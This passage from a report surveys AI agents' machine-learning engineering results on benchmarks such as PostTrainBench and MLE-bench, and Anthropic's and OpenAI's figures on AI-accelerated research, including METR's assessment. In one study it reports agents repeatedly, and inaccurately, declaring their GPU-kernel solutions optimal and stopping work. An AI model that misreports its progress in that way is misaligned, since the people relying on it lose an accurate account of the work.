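| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8 | 79% |

These shares somewhat overstate the agents' progress. The untrained models score low partly because they don't know the tests' question-and-answer format. When tested without that format and given a few worked examples, they score 18.1. Measured from that score, Opus 4.6 closed about 15% of the gap to the official models and Fable 5 about 72%. By either measure, agents went from teaching the models little more than the format to achieving most of the official improvement within a few months.

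Agents probably beat the official models in some cases because they could concentrate on one test, whereas the developers wanted their models to be good at everything. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, trained a Gemma model to get 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The developers had an advantage too, because they used far more computing power.

Results depend a good deal on the kind of test. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that, with the base model Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version on function calling (93.5 against 84.0) and came close on graduate-level science questions (30.5 against 33.3), but was far behind on creative writing, which a model judges (13.6 against 49.2). The lack of an exact check may not explain that gap. Fable 5 averaged 61.5 on creative writing across all four base models, not far below the official 70.2, but got less than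 half the official score on AIME, where every answer is right or wrong.

A single failure can also change the average a lot. Opus 5 scored 1.5 on function calling, the same as the untrained models. The agent may have failed to improve any of the four models, or the judge may have disqualified it, since either would produce that score. If Opus 5 had matched Fable 5 on that test, its average would have been about 39 instead of 34.

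In other benchmarks, agents reproduce published papers (PaperBench) or extend research code (RExBench). *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists only 12 tasks for RExBench. Each task is worth about eight points, so the benchmark can distinguish only agents of very different ability.

### Why the harness matters more

In software, strong models did about as well on SWE-bench Verified with a bare shell as with an elaborate harness, but in machine learning the harness often changes the result greatly, as it did for GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7, about the level of an untrained model, in OpenCode. On MLOps-Bench, a set of production tasks by Tran and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 31.2% of tasks in Codex and 16.9% in a simpler harness.

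Pro² Agent shows what a harness can add. Before writing a solution, it examines the data and the computing limits and lists the problems that might hold the score back. For each problem it searches for possible remedies and gives each one a belief score between 0 and 1. It then tests one change at a time, in an order set by

priority = b / (N + 1)

where *b* is the belief score and *N* is how often it has already worked on that problem. An idea with a belief of 0.8 for a problem that the agent has tried to fix twice gets a priority of 0.27, so an idea with a belief of 0.4 for an untouched problem goes first. If a change improves the score by the expected amount, the agent keeps it and raises its belief in the idea. Otherwise it undoes the change. A second agent rejects any experiment that alters several things at once.

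Chen and colleagues compared Pro² Agent with a plain loop that used the same models. On the 22 easiest MLE-bench tasks, the first complete solution won a medal 57.6% of the time with Pro² Agent and 12.1% with the plain loop. After five evaluated versions, the medal rates were 66.7% and 30.3%. Letting the plain loop look up methods first helped less, raising its rates to 28.8% for the first solution and 36.4% after five versions. Much of the gain therefore came from working out what the problem was, a part of a researcher's job that the models did much better when the harness required it.

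*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals on 17 of the same 22 tasks, using a weaker model, 12 hours per task, and a harness that saves skills from one task for later ones. That result is near the top of the public leaderboard for those tasks, where most of the other leading agents use stronger models.

Long runs also need something to keep the agent working usefully. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) gave agents up to a billion tokens to improve programs with a measurable result. In a run with one existing harness, several agents tried to speed up a GPU kernel and made their last improvement after 231 million tokens. They then kept writing that their solutions were optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they took no action. Restarting the agents didn't help, because each resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

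In Zhang and colleagues' own harness, every session starts fresh. One session reads a summary of all results so far and assigns experiments, and each of the others runs one. This harness had the best final result on every task. On four large software projects, it trailed after a quarter of the budget but led at the end, so short tests would have ranked the harnesses wrongly.

Those four projects were ordinary software, so the harness probably matters on long, open-ended work in general. Its large effect in machine learning may come more from the length of the tasks than from their subject. Claude Opus 5 also did far better in Claude Code than in OpenCode on LoLBench, the set of long development tasks.

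### The same models on software and machine learning

Few researchers have tested one model on software and machine learning under the same conditions. The closest comparisons use scores from separate benchmarks.

| Model | Software | Machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | About 75% of SWE-bench Verified | 38% of RE-Bench runs; 34% of six-hour DeltaML-Bench runs in the tree harness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, at least once | 97% of RE-Bench runs; 19.4% of MLOps-Bench tasks |
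| Claude Opus 5 | 32% of LoLBench's Python tasks; under 50% of SWE-bench Science | 61% of the official improvement on PostTrainBench |

GPT-5 seems much weaker at machine learning than at software engineering mostly because the machine learning benchmarks use longer tasks. An experienced engineer could finish most SWE-bench Verified tasks in under an hour, while RE-Bench and DeltaML-Bench tasks take several hours or more. GPT-5's RE-Bench result is about what its time horizon predicts for tasks of that length.

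The gap between Opus 4.6's results on two machine learning benchmarks is larger than any gap between its results in machine learning and software. Opus 4.6 almost never failed a RE-Bench problem but completed only a fifth of the tasks in MLOps-Bench. The agent knows which number it has to improve in RE-Bench, while in MLOps-Bench it has only a written request, and hidden tests decide the result. Opus 4.6 passed 52.9% of the individual tests in MLOps-Bench, so it often did part of what the request required. The tests seem reasonable, since reviewers judged that nine of ten sampled test suites covered the request properly. Agents have similar trouble with the hidden criteria in sudo L7.

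Software work outside machine learning can be just as hard for Opus 5. Xu and colleagues collected 119 repair and integration tasks from scientific software in 20 fields, including chemistry and materials science, and graded agents' solutions with private tests. Opus 5, the best of eight agents, solved fewer than half of the tasks on its first attempt. Some agents lacked the scientific knowledge, while others fixed the visible symptom but not its cause. Extra scientific guidance raised average scores but didn't reliably produce more complete repairs, and poorly matched guidance could mislead the agent. Much of this would also apply to machine learning code.

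These comparisons suggest that the length of a task and how much the agent has to work out for itself explain more of the variation in scores than whether the task is in software or machine learning. The evidence is rough because the harnesses, time limits and scoring all differ. A better test would pair software and machine learning tasks that take experts equally long and have equally clear requirements, then give both to the same agent.

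### Two ways to read the scores

One reading is that agents are only slightly worse at machine learning engineering than at ordinary coding. They win medals in about three quarters of old Kaggle competitions, do at least as well on RE-Bench as expected from their general time horizons, and now achieve most of the official improvement when they train small language models. In BuggyMLE, too, the difficulty of repairing machine learning code roughly corresponded to the code's size and structure.

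Alternatively, the benchmarks may contain only the parts of machine learning work that a program can score. Researchers who build them have strong reasons to leave out tasks that are slow, expensive or noisy. Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 papers that met their basic criteria. They discarded a paper if reviewers couldn't get its code running within 15 to 20 minutes or if training would take more than a day, which left 48. Foster and colleagues needed 200 chips for a full day to test each version of their agent, even though every task ran on a single chip. Research on the largest models is far too big in scale to include in such a benchmark.

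Software benchmarks select their tasks too. Jimenez and colleagues kept only about 2% of the pull requests they collected for SWE-bench, but those they kept are bug fixes with tests, which maintainers need every day. MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench and PostTrainBench reward any higher score achieved within their rules, whatever the reason for it, and a higher score is only part of what researchers need.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different work. The evidence that agents are good at machine learning engineering on a fixed task is strong. The evidence for research engineering is much weaker, because someone else has usually chosen the measure, the baseline and the time limit, as in BuggyMLE. The failed training run on PostTrainBench and the agents' claim that their kernel was optimal both involved such a decision, and no test showed the agent its mistake in either case.

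## What AI companies' own research work shows

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own agents every day on research that nobody has turned into a benchmark, and both publish figures about it. The figures measure code written (the share or number of lines that come from a model), tasks completed (work that an agent finishes, with or without help) and acceleration (how much faster a company's models improve than they would without the agents). A model can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much, because other work may take up most of the time.

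Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If a tool makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project, and an agent does it ten times as fast. The project then goes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, since the researcher would still have to wait for training runs, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

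### Code written

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The figure counts only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. It also excludes scripts and experimental code, which make up much of what a researcher writes. Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude's share is 90% or more when all code is included.

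The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote at least 80% of that code, the rest is at most 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Claude's code therefore seems to be mostly an addition to what people used to write, although the 80% is a company-wide share and may not hold exactly for the typical engineer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, which no company would have paid for.

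Employees' own estimates are also high. In a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at 12 in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

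An internal Anthropic study from October found that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before people merge it. In a test on old changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

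### Tasks handed over

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

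Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5, where an AI would find a problem, work out a solution, and build, test and deploy it.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A level describes how people and agents divide a job, not how much time the agents save. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Claude also helps with the work at AL3, so the true figure could be higher, but the index doesn't show by how much.

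OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment, and that its evidence is mostly about spending. This is a fair criticism of the best-known figure, that in mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. The figure also counts the time agents spend without making progress.

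Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI's generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so many of those successes were joint work. The classifier also leaves out tasks whose outcome it can't determine, so the figures probably underrepresent research with unclear results.

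Naam sees no progress on dependable work in the same data. By his calculation, the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. Both readings can be right. Suppose the 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes while the success rate on three-hour tasks doubles from 23% to 46%. On the type of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon would then grow from just under an hour to about two hours and 20 minutes. Agents would be much more useful, but only to researchers who check their work.

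OpenAI also reports that researchers gave agents harder and longer work over the year, so a constant success rate at a given length may understate how much agents improved. The classifier's estimates of human time may not fully capture this change in the tasks.

### The pace of progress

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the Risk Report that Anthropic published on its models in August. The company believed that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

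That month METR began an assessment inside the company that lasted until the end of October. Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of its models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The table compares this with other estimates from 2026.

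| Estimate | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | Significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index with other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

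METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

By these numbers, Anthropic and METR disagree less than they seem to. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But METR's baseline is Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when its researchers already had some help from AI, so the gain over research with no AI would be larger. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but the data are too uncertain to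 settle whether it has.

The finding depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz finds the doubling unsurprising but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He thinks the newer internal models make that argument untenable. The finding also depends on the analysis, since Lorica reports that different ways of handling the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raises. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Automatic rewards work best on such tasks, so models may be improving more slowly at everything else.

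METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

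The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but its safety rules give it a reason to avoid announcing a dramatic acceleration. METR's involvement only partly solves this problem, because METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied. OpenAI's research figures have had no comparable review, though OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind them.

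### From running an experiment to choosing one

These measures don't show much about which parts of the research process agents can do. Agents are clearly strong at implementation. Anthropic judges that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and results on its training-code task support this. Claude also did well when nobody had specified a method. In May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended requests in Claude Code, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would have needed two to three days. The problem was open-ended, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped.

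Agents can also run a whole series of experiments when someone has defined the goal. A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing 97% of the gap would mean reaching 79.4%. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves.

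Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents may have found something that works mainly under the test conditions. In August, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making models behave as intended, had mitigated all ten failures they targeted, though these agents also knew what they were trying to fix.

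Results were worse when other researchers judged them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Rerunning one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the agents failed after the code worked, when they had to decide whether the results supported a conclusion.

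Anthropic has tested that sort of decision more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models read each session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

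The test used moments where people had chosen badly, which left room to do better. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of comparisons. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, the model would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of researchers' decisions had room for improvement. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is as good as a researcher's. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than choosing what to investigate.

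People still make that larger choice at both companies. OpenAI says that its staff set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It classifies its agents' output using a taxonomy of research work from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, whose six phases run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens that agents wrote, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because plans are short whoever writes them. But METR reached a similar conclusion from interviews in which Anthropic's staff said that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR did see signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

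Agents may speed up research a great deal even if they never learn to choose good questions. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, progress mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is work that Claude does well. On this view, people who only set direction could each steer far more work than before. Consistent with this argument, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that finding and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

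The argument is strongest for visible faults. When tens of thousands of jobs crash, an agent can identify what to fix and check whether the fix worked. Silent bugs and lucky random seeds give no such signal, so someone still has to separate real improvements from false ones before the company builds them into its next model.
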